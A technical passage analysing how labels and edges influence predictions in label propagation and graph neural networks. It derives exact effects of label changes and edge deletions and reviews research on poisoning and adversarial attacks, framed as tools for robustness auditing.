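The inverse exists if every connected part of the graph contains at least one labelled node. Zhu proves that the starting values of the unlabelled nodes do not affect the result. The proof assumes that every pair of nodes has an edge, so a fixed share of the starting values disappears in each round. In a sparse graph the starting values take longer to disappear, because some nodes have no labelled neighbour.

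The smallest interesting case is a chain of four nodes. At one end is a node labelled 1, then come two unlabelled nodes $a$ and $b$, and at the other end is a node labelled 0. Here

$$L_{UU} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{UU}^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{UL}\,y_L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

so $a$ has score 2/3 and $b$ has score 1/3. Each is the average of its two neighbours, as it should be.

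### Influence as a stopping probability

With $K = L_{UU}^{-1} W_{UL}$, the score of an unlabelled node $v$ is $\sum_j K_{vj}\,y_j$, summed over the labelled nodes, so $K_{vj}$ is the derivative of that score with respect to label $j$. Wang and Leskovec (2020), in *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation*, define label influence as the same gradient, taken after a fixed number of rounds of propagation.

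*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003), which introduced this solution, interprets these derivatives using a random walk. The walk starts at $v$ and at each step moves to a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to the edge weight. It stops at the first labelled node it reaches. The score of $v$ is the probability that this node is labelled 1.

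Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, derive this by looking at the first step of the walk. The probability that a walk from node $i$ ends at a 1 is the average, over the possible first steps, of the probability of ending at a 1 from there. The stable scores satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so they equal these probabilities. Setting label $j$ to 1 and all the others to 0 then shows that $K_{vj}$ is the probability that a walk from $v$ stops at node $j$.

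In the chain, a walk from $a$ moves to the node labelled 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to $b$, and from there it returns to $a$ with probability 1/2 and starts again. The walk therefore ends at the node labelled 1 with probability $\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$.

The influences on a node are therefore never negative and add up to one. A label has no influence on the target if every route between them passes through another labelled node, because the walk always stops before reaching that label.

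### Changing labels

Bengio and colleagues point out that the matrix which spreads the labels depends only on the graph, so the scores are linear in the labels. Changing label $j$ from 1 to 0 lowers the score of $v$ by exactly $K_{vj}$, and changing several labels lowers it by the sum of their influences. The margin of a node predicted as class 1 is $2y_v - 1$, so it falls by twice as much as the score. The first-order estimate is therefore exact however many labels change.

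A node with twelve neighbours, nine labelled 1 and three labelled 0, has a score of 9/12, or 0.75. A walk from the node stops after one step, so each neighbour has an influence of 1/12. Changing three of the 1s to 0s lowers the score to 0.5, a tie, and changing a fourth lowers it to 0.417 and flips the prediction. Recomputing the average gives the same numbers.

When the influences are unequal, sorting finds the smallest flipping set. An auditor changes the labels that support the predicted class, from largest influence to smallest, until the score crosses the threshold. No other set of the same size can lower the score further, because none has a larger total influence. The sort therefore also yields a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget (here, any smaller number of labels) can flip the prediction.

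The score alone does not determine this number. A second node might also have a score of 0.75 but receive 0.28 of it from a single label, so changing that one label would be enough. An auditor who looked only at margins would consider the two nodes equally secure.

With more than two classes, the sort still works but must be run once for each rival class. Changing a label from the predicted class to the rival shifts the difference between their scores by $2K_{vj}$, and changing a label from a third class to the rival shifts it by $K_{vj}$. The answer is the smallest set of label changes found across all rivals.

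Removing a label is a different operation from changing it, since the node becomes unlabelled and acquires a score of its own. Call that score $h_j$. Holding the node at $h_j$ would leave every other score the same as letting it settle there, so removing the label has the same effect as changing it from $y_j$ to $h_j$. The score of $v$ changes by exactly

$$K_{vj}\,(h_j - y_j).$$

Removing a label that agrees with its surroundings therefore has little effect, even if reversing it would have a large one. Suppose one of the nine neighbours labelled 1 has no other links. Without its label, this neighbour takes the target's score, and the target's score falls by 0.023 to 8/11. Changing the label to 0 would instead lower the target's score by 0.083. An auditor who suspects that a label is wrong should calculate the effect of changing it, and one who is considering whether to discard it should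 calculate the effect of removing it.

These results also depend on the 0.5 threshold, which does not always classify well. On images of the digits 1 and 2, Zhu and colleagues found that most scores were close to 1, so the threshold put most images in one class. They improved accuracy by rescaling each class's total score to match the expected class proportions. With this rescaling, changing a label changes both the target's score and the totals that determine the threshold. The scores are still linear in the labels, but sorting by influence no longer guarantees finding the smallest set of label changes that flips the prediction.

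### Labels that affect many predictions

The sort applies to only one node. Someone protecting a whole system would rather know which few labels could spoil the most predictions, which is much harder to work out. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, describe this problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

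The difficulty comes from the threshold. The effects of label changes on the scores add up, but their effects on the number of flipped predictions do not, because a change that flips nothing alone may flip many nodes in combination with another. The hardness follows by reduction from maximum coverage, the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ sets from a collection to cover the most items. Each set becomes a node labelled 1, and each item becomes an unlabelled node linked to the sets that contain it. An item in $d$ sets is also linked to $d-1$ nodes of its own labelled 0. Its score is $d/(2d-1)$, just above one half, so changing the label of any one of its sets flips its prediction. Choosing the $k$ most damaging labels to change is then the same as choosing the $k$ sets that cover the most items.

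A greedy search repeatedly changes whichever label flips the most predictions at that step, which Liu and colleagues call myopic. For the node with twelve neighbours, the first three changes flip nothing, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing them. Liu and colleagues instead give each label a probability of being changed, replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, and adjust all the probabilities together to maximise the expected damage. On the text collection rcv1 with 1,000 labels, this method did better than the greedy search for larger numbers of changes.

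On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, changing three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%. Using more labels made the predictions more resistant, but the number of changes needed also depended on the dataset. With 1,000 labels, reaching an error rate of about 50% took about 5 changes on the digits and about 30 on rcv1. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the true classes of the unlabelled nodes with predicted ones. An auditor does not know the true classes, so this suggests that the predictions are an adequate substitute when looking for dangerous labels.

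In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tried a way of ranking the labels that takes less computation. They replaced $K_{vj}$ with the probability that the walk reaches label $j$ in its first step, which ignores every route through an unlabelled node. For each label, they then counted the unlabelled nodes on which it had more than half of this direct influence. In the chain, the direct influence of the 1 on $a$ is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The 0 has no direct influence on $a$, so the 1 counts as having all of it.

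To test the ranking, they reversed one label at a time, reran the algorithm and compared the count for each label with the resulting error rate. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99, depending on the data, the algorithm and the measure of correlation. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ for the two rankings. Label spreading is a variant that lets a labelled node's value differ from its label.

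| Task | Label propagation | Label spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Photograph of a cat or a ship | 0.41–0.43 | 0.30–0.35 |
| rcv1 text classification | 0.47–0.56 | 0.42–0.43 |

The shortcut is therefore nearly perfect on one task and mediocre on another. Choosing 20 labels to attack on the digits took it about 8 seconds, compared with 30 for Liu and colleagues' probabilistic method and 86 for the greedy one. But these graphs were dense, with an edge between every pair of images, weighted by similarity. Cora has about four links per node and labels on 5.2% of its nodes. If the labels were scattered at random, about 80% of nodes with four links would have no labelled neighbour, so every direct influence on them would be zero. The shortcut also offers little advantage for a single target, because solving one linear system gives the exact influence of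 every label.

### Why edges are different

The scores are not linear in the edge weights because the solution contains the inverse of $L_{UU}$, which depends on those weights. Deleting a single edge changes this matrix in a simple way, so the exact effect is easy to compare with the estimate.

Take an edge of weight 1 between two unlabelled nodes $i$ and $j$. Let $e_i$ be the column with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $b = e_i - e_j$. If the edge has weight $w$, it contributes $w\,bb^\top$ to $L_{UU}$, which adds $w$ to the two degrees and $-w$ to the two entries that link the nodes. The other side of the equation $L_{UU}\,y_U = W_{UL}\,y_L$ does not involve this edge. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

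$$\frac{dy_U}{dw} = -L_{UU}^{-1}\,b\,(y_i - y_j).$$

Deletion changes $w$ by −1. If $g = L_{UU}^{-1} e_v$, the first-order estimate of the change in the target's score is therefore

$$(g_i - g_j)(y_i - y_j).$$

An audit can compute this product for every edge between unlabelled nodes by solving only two linear systems, one for $y_U$ and one for $g$. The estimate is zero for an edge between nodes with equal scores.

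For the exact effect we need the inverse of $L_{UU} - bb^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this form:

$$\left(L_{UU} - bb^\top\right)^{-1} = L_{UU}^{-1} + \frac{L_{UU}^{-1}\,bb^\top L_{UU}^{-1}}{1 - R}, \qquad R = b^\top L_{UU}^{-1}\,b.$$

Multiplying by $W_{UL}\,y_L$ and subtracting the original scores gives

$$\text{exact change} = \frac{(g_i - g_j)(y_i - y_j)}{1 - R} = \frac{\text{first-order estimate}}{1 - R}.$$

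*Spectral Subspace Sparsification* (2018) states the corresponding formula for edges of any weight, for the Laplacian of a whole graph.

We can check the correction by deleting the middle edge of the chain, which raises the score of $a$ from 2/3 to 1, a change of 1/3. The estimate is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac19$, which is too small by a factor of three. Since $R$ is 2/3, dividing the estimate by $1 - R$ gives the correct change.

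### What makes the error large

The quantity $R$ comes from treating the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a one-ohm resistor. Zhu and colleagues note that if the nodes labelled 1 are connected to a one-volt source and the nodes labelled 0 are grounded, the voltages at the unlabelled nodes are the label propagation scores. $R$ is the effective resistance between the two ends of the edge when all the labelled nodes are joined into one. It is 1 if the current has no route other than the edge itself. Each alternative route lowers it, including routes through the labelled nodes.

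A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. *Compact Redistricting Plans Have Many Spanning Trees* (2021) explains that the effective resistance $R$ of an edge is also the probability that a spanning tree chosen uniformly at random contains it. Its example graph has 8 spanning trees, 5 of which contain the chosen edge, so $R$ is 5/8. If this were a label propagation graph with its labelled nodes merged into one, deleting that edge would move the scores 8/3 times as far as the first-order estimate.

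Simple bounds on $R$ give bounds on the error without solving a linear system. If either end of the edge has $d$ links, $R$ is at least $1/d$, so the exact change is at least $d/(d-1)$ times the estimate. With four links, which is about Cora's average, the estimate is at least 25% too small. For an upper bound, suppose the edge belongs to a loop of $k$ edges. The rest of the loop is an alternative route with a resistance of $k-1$, so $R$ is at most $1 - 1/k$ and the exact change is at most $k$ times the estimate. For an edge in a triangle, the exact change is therefore at most three times the estimate.

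The formula breaks down at $R = 1$. *Electrical Flows over Spanning Trees* (2019) treats the corresponding case for a whole graph, where all the current between an edge's two ends flows through that edge. In label propagation, deleting an edge with $R = 1$ cuts some nodes off from every label, so they no longer get a score.

The factor $1/(1-R)$ depends on the edge but not on the target, so the estimate always has the right sign and, for a given deletion, ranks the affected nodes correctly. An influence audit instead ranks the edges for a given node. This ranking can be wrong because the error differs from edge to edge.

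For example, let a target $t$ have five links. Two go to labelled nodes, one with label 1 and one with label 0. The others go to three unlabelled nodes:

- $a$, whose only other link is to a node labelled 1;
- $c$, whose only other link is to a node labelled 0;
- $b$, which has four other links, to three nodes labelled 1 and one labelled 0.

The score of $t$ is 0.553, so the prediction is class 1.

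| Deleted edge | First-order estimate | $R$ | Exact change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ to $b$ | −0.033 | 0.37 | −0.053 | 0.500 |
| $t$ to $a$ | −0.029 | 0.57 | −0.068 | 0.485 |

Deleting the link to $a$ flips the prediction, and deleting the link to $b$ produces a tie. The estimates instead imply that the link to $b$ matters more and that neither deletion flips the prediction. The estimate is worse for $a$ because $a$ has only one other link, so fewer alternative routes connect it to the target.

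The correction is computationally feasible for a shortlist of edges. Solving one more linear system per edge gives $R$, and the auditor can reuse that value for every other target in the graph.

### Twelve neighbours again

Edges to labelled nodes follow the same rule, with $b = e_i$ for the unlabelled end $i$. For insertions, the exact change is the first-order estimate divided by $1 + R$ instead of $1 - R$. First-order estimates therefore understate the effect of deletions and overstate that of insertions. Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Maximizing Influence of Leaders in Social Networks*, derive the insertion formula for a model of public opinion with the same closed form, in which a few leaders never change their minds and everyone else averages their neighbours' opinions.

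For the node with nine neighbours labelled 1 and three labelled 0, $R$ is 1/12 for each of its edges. The error for one edit is small. Deleting a neighbour labelled 1 lowers the score by 0.0227, compared with an estimate of 0.0208. But an audit for a flipping set has to cover several edits together.

| Repeated $k$ times | Exact score | Flips at | First-order estimate | Flips at, by the estimate |
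|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a label from 1 to 0 | $(9-k)/12$ | 4 | $0.75 - k/12$ | 4 |
| Delete a neighbour labelled 1 | $(9-k)/(12-k)$ | 7 | $0.75 - k/48$ | never |
| Add a neighbour labelled 0 | $9/(12+k)$ | 7 | $0.75 - k/16$ | 5 |

After seven deletions, the node has two neighbours labelled 1 and three labelled 0, so its true score is 0.4, but the estimate is still 0.604. After all nine deletions, the remaining neighbours are all labelled 0 and the true score is zero, but the estimate is 0.5625. For insertions, the estimate falls below the threshold after five, when the true score is 9/17, or 0.529.

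The divisor explains both errors. For $k$ deletions of this kind it is $1 - k/12$, which falls from 11/12 for one edge to 5/12 for seven. For $k$ insertions it is $1 + k/12$. Each deletion has a larger effect than the one before, since fewer neighbours remain to share the average, and each insertion has a smaller effect. Zhou and Zhang prove that insertions also have a diminishing effect on the total opinion in any connected network when the new edges come from leaders with opinion 1. Choosing such edges greedily therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible increase. That guarantee does not extend to deletions, whose effects grow in the example.

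Correcting each edge's estimate separately does not solve the problem, because the effect of deleting several edges together is not the sum of their exact individual effects. Nine times the exact effect of a single deletion is 0.205, which would leave the score at 0.545 and the prediction unchanged. This also makes it harder to find sets of edges in trained networks.

The first-order estimates also misleadingly give an insertion three times the effect of a deletion. Any combination of seven edits flips the prediction, because the prediction depends only on whether the neighbours labelled 1 outnumber those labelled 0, and each edit reduces the difference of six by one. An auditor could therefore multiply the margin by the node's degree before differentiating. This gives the difference, which is linear in the edge weights and has the same sign as the margin, so its first-order estimate correctly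 gives seven for both kinds of edit. The method is exact here because all the neighbours have fixed labels. If some were unlabelled, their scores would change with the edit, and the difference would no longer be linear in general.

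## How far label propagation predicts a graph neural network's sensitivities

Label propagation gives the exact influence of every label on a chosen node from one linear system, with no training. If a trained graph neural network had similar sensitivities, an auditor could find its critical labels and edges without differentiating the network. Wang and Leskovec proved a theorem that connects the two methods, but it holds only on average and compares a change in a node's label with a change in its features.

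### Feature influence and label influence

The theorem measures a GCN's sensitivity by a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of one node's outputs with respect to another node's input features. Let $x_a^{(k)}$ be the output for node $a$ after $k$ layers, and let $x_b$ be the input features of node $b$. The feature influence of $b$ on $a$ is

$$I_f(a,b;k) = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_a^{(k)}}{\partial x_b}\right]\right\|_1 .$$

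The expectation averages over a random pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and the norm sums the absolute values of all entries. Dividing each node's feature influence on $a$ by the total over all nodes gives the normalised feature influence $\tilde I_f$, so the normalised values sum to one.

The label influence $I_l(a,b;k)$ is the derivative of $a$'s label propagation score after $k$ rounds with respect to the label of $b$. As $k$ grows, it approaches the probability that a random walk from $a$ stops at $b$. If $\beta$ is the fraction of nodes without labels, the theorem is

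$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_l(a,b;k)\big] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta^j\, \tilde I_f(a,b;j),$$

where the expectation on the left averages over which nodes have labels. On Cora, with labels on 5.2% of the nodes, $\beta$ is 0.948. For $k=2$, the sum therefore gives a weight of 0.948 to the influence in a one-layer network and 0.899 to that in a two-layer network.

The right-hand side describes the effect of changing $b$'s features while the network's weights stay fixed. In a GCN, $b$'s label acts only through training, so the theorem does not cover the effect of relabelling $b$ and retraining. It does not cover edge edits either, since neither side contains a derivative with respect to an edge.

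### Why both sides are random walks

The proof starts from a result in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) for a GCN in which each layer takes the plain average of a node and its neighbours, using an averaging matrix $P$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a sum over all paths of $k$ steps from $a$ to $b$. Each path contributes the product of the averaging weights along it, the trained weights and the slopes of the ReLUs. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative, so it either passes a small change on or blocks it.

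Xu and colleagues assume that every route through the hidden units is open with the same probability $\rho$, whatever the node, its features or the weights. Writing $\Theta$ for the product of the weight matrices, the average Jacobian is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_a^{(k)}}{\partial x_b}\right] = \rho\,(P^k)_{ab}\,\Theta^\top .$$

Only $(P^k)_{ab}$ depends on $b$. The other factors cancel in the normalisation, which leaves $\tilde I_f(a,b;k) = (P^k)_{ab}$, the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $a$ ends at $b$. In effect, the assumption replaces the GCN with an SGC.

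In label propagation, a walk counts only if it meets no labelled node before it reaches $b$. Wang and Leskovec assume that each node has a label independently of the others. A walk of $j$ steps then avoids labelled nodes with probability $\beta^j$, and summing over the walks gives the theorem.

This last step is slightly inaccurate. The theorem assumes $a$ is unlabelled, so after one round the label influence of a neighbour $b$ is exactly $P_{ab}$, but the formula gives $\beta P_{ab}$. The extra $\beta$ multiplies every node's influence, so it does not affect the ranking. Repeated visits can affect the ranking, because the formula includes walks that reach $b$, leave and return, while label propagation stops them on the first visit.

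### What the averages leave out

In a trained network, the features and weights, rather than chance, determine whether each hidden ReLU unit at each node is on or off for a given input. If all the hidden units at one neighbour are off, small changes passing through that neighbour have no effect on the target. Under the theorem, that route would still have the same influence as an equally likely walk through an active neighbour.

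Averaging over labels causes a similar problem. Suppose the only route from $a$ to $b$ passes through a node $c$. If $c$ has a label, $b$'s label has no influence on $a$, although $b$'s features may still affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for $a$. The theorem averages this case with cases where $c$ has no label. An auditor has one labelling and one trained network, so an equality between averages does not determine how influences rank in that network.

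Plain averaging also weights neighbors differently from Kipf and Welling's original GCN. In the fraud example, the suspicious account has three links, so plain averaging gives both the obscure partner and the marketplace a weight of 1/4. The original GCN gives the partner 0.35 and the marketplace 0.05. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are close when nodes have similar degrees, but degrees in a payment network can be very unequal.

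The norm and the normalisation remove the sign and size of the effect, both of which an auditor needs. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, restored them under the same ReLU assumption. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector to the features of every node in a set $T$. Let $g$ be the amount by which this vector favours a rival class over the predicted one, according to the averaged network. The prediction for $v$ flips to that rival if

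$$g \sum_{i \in T} (P^k)_{vi} > \text{margin of } v \text{ over the rival}.$$

The walk probabilities show how strongly the change reaches $v$. The trained weights determine $g$, which can be negative, and help determine the margin. Label propagation provides neither $g$ nor the margin.

Walk probabilities can still guide an attacker who cannot see the model. Ma and colleagues assumed a distribution for the unknown thresholds and chose nodes greedily, which lowered the accuracy of three kinds of graph network significantly more than the baseline attacks did. However, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma (2020) found that attacks based on a random-walk importance score greatly raised the loss but did not significantly raise the misclassification rate. Each additional attacked node flipped fewer predictions than the last, and a greedy correction for this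 made the attack effective.

Xu and colleagues compared random walks with trained GCNs on Cora using heat maps of the influences on selected nodes. The maps look similar, but they use one colour for every probability above 0.2, so they cannot show the order of the largest influences. No published study appears to compare how label propagation and a trained graph network rank the same labels or edges by influence.

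### One graph, two critical edges

The earlier chain of four nodes shows how far the rankings can differ. It runs from a node labelled 1 through $a$ and $b$ to a node labelled 0. Label propagation scores $a$ at 2/3, a margin of 1/3 in favour of class 1.

Now apply an SGC with one round of plain averaging and fixed weights. Each node contributes one number, its score for class 1 minus its score for class 0. Let this number be 0.5 for the node labelled 1, −2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. The margin of $a$ is $(0.5 - 2 + 3)/3 = 0.5$, so the SGC also predicts class 1. (The labelled nodes may have other links that help the SGC fit their labels. Those links do not change label propagation's result for $a$, because its walks stop at labelled nodes.)

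| Deleted edge | Margin of $a$, label propagation | Margin of $a$, SGC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| $a$ to the node labelled 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| $a$ to $b$ | 1 | −0.75 |
| $b$ to the node labelled 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Each method has one critical edge, and the two edges differ. Removing $b$ strengthens label propagation's prediction, because $b$ connects $a$ to the opposing label, but it flips the SGC's prediction, because $b$'s features are the main evidence for class 1. An auditor who used label propagation as a substitute for the SGC would choose an edge whose deletion leaves the SGC's margin unchanged, and would consider the SGC's critical edge harmless.

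In label propagation, a label adds only to the score of its own class. In a graph neural network, trained weights can make a single feature raise one class's score and lower another's, so with more than two classes, a neighbour's effect on the margin also depends on which rival class is closest.

### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Label propagation and a graph neural network can be about equally accurate and still differ greatly in how many edits they withstand. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) compared them on several citation networks, using the spreading variant of label propagation, run for ten rounds. The table gives test accuracy with labels on most nodes and with only 20 training labels per class.

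| Dataset | GCN, most nodes labelled | Label propagation, most nodes labelled | GCN, 20 per class | Label propagation, 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 87.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 15.1% |
| Cora | 87.6% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 13.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 15.8% |
| Pubmed | 85.3% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 37.5% |

With few labels, the label propagation tested was about as accurate as guessing, so its sensitivities can't substitute for a graph neural network's in that setting. This matters because the usual Cora task has equally few labels.

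To test robustness, the researchers took correctly classified nodes and linked each one to nodes of a single wrong class, starting with those that had the most similar features, until the prediction changed. With most nodes labelled, label propagation generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many added links as the GCN. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a node that originally had one link withstood more than ten added links.

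An auditor who relied on label propagation in this test would therefore report flipping sets less than half as large as the GCN's. These smaller sets are not a cautious lower bound, because the test added neighbours that resembled the target, and such neighbours change a GCN's averaged features relatively little. In tests on synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that adding neighbours with very different features was much more effective against GCNs and SGCs. Label propagation uses only labels, so it cannot distinguish these neighbours from any others with the same label.

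Some of the GCN's extra robustness is also undesirable. Enough new links can change a node's most likely true class, and an accurate model should then change its prediction. On the synthetic graphs, the researchers could calculate the point at which the class changed. When the features carried little information about the class, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness lay beyond that point, compared with 13.7% for label propagation. Under an attack that added random neighbours of the other class, label propagation was the least robust by the usual measure. But when features were least informative, it was the most robust by a measure that counted only changes that preserved the most likely class.

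Label propagation and the graph neural network may predict different classes for the same node. *Enhancing the Influence of Labels on Unlabeled Nodes in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports such disagreements on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the GCN was less accurate on the nodes where they occurred. For those nodes, label propagation would identify the labels that support a class the GCN did not predict. An auditor can easily check whether the two predictions agree before using label propagation.

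Even when label propagation and a GCN predict the same class, they can depend on labels to different degrees. *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that both methods are more accurate on nodes closer to labelled ones, but that the pattern is stronger for label propagation. A GCN also uses node features, which may reduce its dependence on nearby labels.

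Propagating the network's own predictions instead of the raw labels adds some of the missing information, because the predictions depend on the features and trained weights. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network*, used this approach to decide where to attach fake nodes, and their attack did more damage than earlier injection attacks. However, the propagation step still treats the predictions as fixed starting values and does not recalculate the hidden layers after an edit.

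### A common source for both methods

*A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (Jia and Benson, 2021) provides a sound statistical basis for the analogy. Its model takes the graph as given and treats the features and numerical outcomes of all nodes as jointly Gaussian. One part of the model links each node's outcome to its own features, and the other makes connected nodes tend to have similar features and outcomes (homophily).

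Let $N = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ holds the degrees, and let $Q = I + \omega N$. The number $\omega$ sets how much the formulas smooth over the graph, and it is larger when the outcome has stronger homophily or more noise. The best prediction depends on what the predictor can observe. If it sees only the labels $y_L$, or only the features $X$, the expected outcomes are respectively

$$\bar y_U = -Q_{UU}^{-1}Q_{UL}\,y_L \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar y = Q^{-1}X\theta,$$

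where $\theta$ holds one coefficient per feature. The first formula is a variant of label propagation. The second is a linear graph convolution, which differs from an SGC mainly in using $Q^{-1}$ instead of $S^K$ to average the features. If the predictor sees both, it computes the linear graph convolution and then uses label propagation to spread the errors at the labelled nodes.

Jia and Benson tested these predictors on synthetic data with 1,000 nodes and four features. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variation that each method explained.

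| Homophily | Label propagation | Linear graph convolution | Both combined | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Label propagation is therefore a reasonable model of the data when homophily is strong and the features add little. But even when it predicts accurately, its sensitivities may differ from the graph neural network's. Differentiating both formulas shows when the sensitivities match.

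With $\theta$ fixed, the derivative of the combined prediction with respect to the labels is $-Q_{UU}^{-1}Q_{UL}$, the same as in label propagation. For this predictor, label propagation therefore gives the correct direct influence of every label, even though it ignores features. Working through the matrix blocks also shows that the features of labelled nodes have no direct effect on the other nodes' predictions, because the labels of those nodes already provide the relevant information.

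For the linear graph convolution on its own, however, the influence of $b$'s features on $v$ is $(Q^{-1})_{vb}\,\theta$, so labelled nodes do not block the walks and the trained coefficients determine the sign. Walk probabilities rank the nodes correctly if every node's features change by the same vector, but may not if the changes differ. A standard GCN is similar to the linear graph convolution in that it uses labels only to fit its weights.

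Labels do spread across the graph during training. *On the Equivalence of Decoupled Graph Convolution Network and Label Propagation* (2020) analyses networks that first classify each node from its own features and then average the results over the graph. Training such a network is equivalent to copying each labelled node's label to the nodes around it and training the feature classifier on the copied labels. Each copied label's weight is proportional to the graph's averaging weight between the two nodes times the probability that the classifier currently gives that class at the receiving node. These weights change during training, whereas label propagation's influences depend only on the graph and on which nodes have labels.

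## Sensitivity to edges and nodes when the trained weights stay fixed

If the trained weights stay fixed, one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the margin with respect to every edge, present or absent. Each estimate is easy to check, because computing the exact change takes only one more run of the network.

### Differentiating the margin

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) states the rule behind a widely used attack on graph networks, which multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to an adjacency entry by +1 for an insertion or −1 for a deletion. An audit uses the target's margin instead of the loss. An undirected edge occupies two entries, $A_{ab}$ and $A_{ba}$. If the software treats them as separate inputs, the auditor has to add their derivatives before applying the sign.

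A two-layer GCN computes the margin of a target $v$ in four steps:

1. Multiply each node's features by the first weight matrix. Call the result for node $j$ $p_j$.
2. Average over the graph: $z_k = \sum_j S_{kj}\,p_j$.
3. Replace negative numbers with zero: $h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$.
4. Average again at the target and compare two classes: $M_v = \sum_k S_{vk}\,(h_k \cdot u)$, where $u$ is the column of the second weight matrix for the predicted class minus the column for its strongest rival.

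The graph enters at steps 2 and 4, so the derivative with respect to an edge's weight $w$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dM_v}{dw} = \sum_k \frac{dS_{vk}}{dw}\,(h_k\cdot u) \;+\; \sum_k S_{vk}\; u\cdot\Big(\mathbf 1\{z_k>0\}\odot\sum_j \frac{dS_{kj}}{dw}\,p_j\Big).$$

The first part is the change in the weights the target uses to average its neighbours, and the second is the change in the hidden values being averaged. The indicator is the slope of the ReLU, and $\odot$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication.

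It remains to differentiate $S$. If the edge joins $a$ and $b$, and $\tilde d_a$ and $\tilde d_b$ are their degrees plus one, then

$$\frac{dS_{ab}}{dw} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_a \tilde d_b}}\left(1 - \frac{w}{2\tilde d_a} - \frac{w}{2\tilde d_b}\right), \qquad \frac{dS_{aj}}{dw} = -\frac{S_{aj}}{2\tilde d_a}, \qquad \frac{dS_{aa}}{dw} = -\frac{S_{aa}}{\tilde d_a},$$

where $j$ is any other neighbour of $a$. The same formulas hold for $b$. The last two come entirely from renormalising the degrees. Deleting the link between the suspicious account, which has 3 links, and the marketplace, which has 99, changes 204 entries of $S$, and only two of them belong to the link itself.

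A two-layer GCN uses features only from nodes within two steps of the target. An edge between a node two steps away and a node three steps away can still affect the target's output, because it changes the nearer node's degree and therefore the weight of that node's features.

With more than two classes, the auditor should calculate the estimate for every rival class, as in label propagation, because an edit may change which one is strongest.

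### The fraud example again

The one-layer SGC from the fraud example has no ReLU, so any error in the first-order estimate comes from the degrees. The original margin was 0.507.

| Deleted link | First-order estimate | Exact change | Estimated margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure partner | −0.498 | −0.783 | 0.009 | −0.276 |
| Third partner | −0.187 | −0.255 | 0.320 | 0.252 |
| Marketplace | +0.231 | +0.265 | 0.738 | 0.772 |

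The ranking is correct, with the critical link first, but that link's estimated margin is still just above zero. An auditor who looked only for predicted flips would therefore wrongly conclude that no single deletion changes the verdict.

The link's entry in $S$ is $w/\sqrt{(3+w)(1+w)}$, and the estimate is too small because the slope of this entry rises from 0.22 when the link is intact to 0.58 when it is almost gone. Lowering $w$ also lowers the degrees, which offsets much of the lost weight at first but less of it later.

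This error is largest at nodes with few links. If both ends of an edge have $d$ links, the first-order estimate of the fall in the edge's own entry is $d/(d+1)$ of the true fall. The estimate is half the true fall for nodes with one link, 80% for nodes with four and 99% for nodes with 99. For an edge inserted between two nodes that each have $d$ links, the estimate is too large by a factor of $(d+2)/(d+1)$.

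### Hidden units that switch on or off

In a nonlinear network, a gradient can wrongly predict the effect of a discrete change. A simple example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x=0$. If $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises by 1, but the gradient usually predicts no change because the derivative at 0 is undefined and software usually sets it to 0. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain why gradients can mislead an attacker who can only add or remove whole edges.

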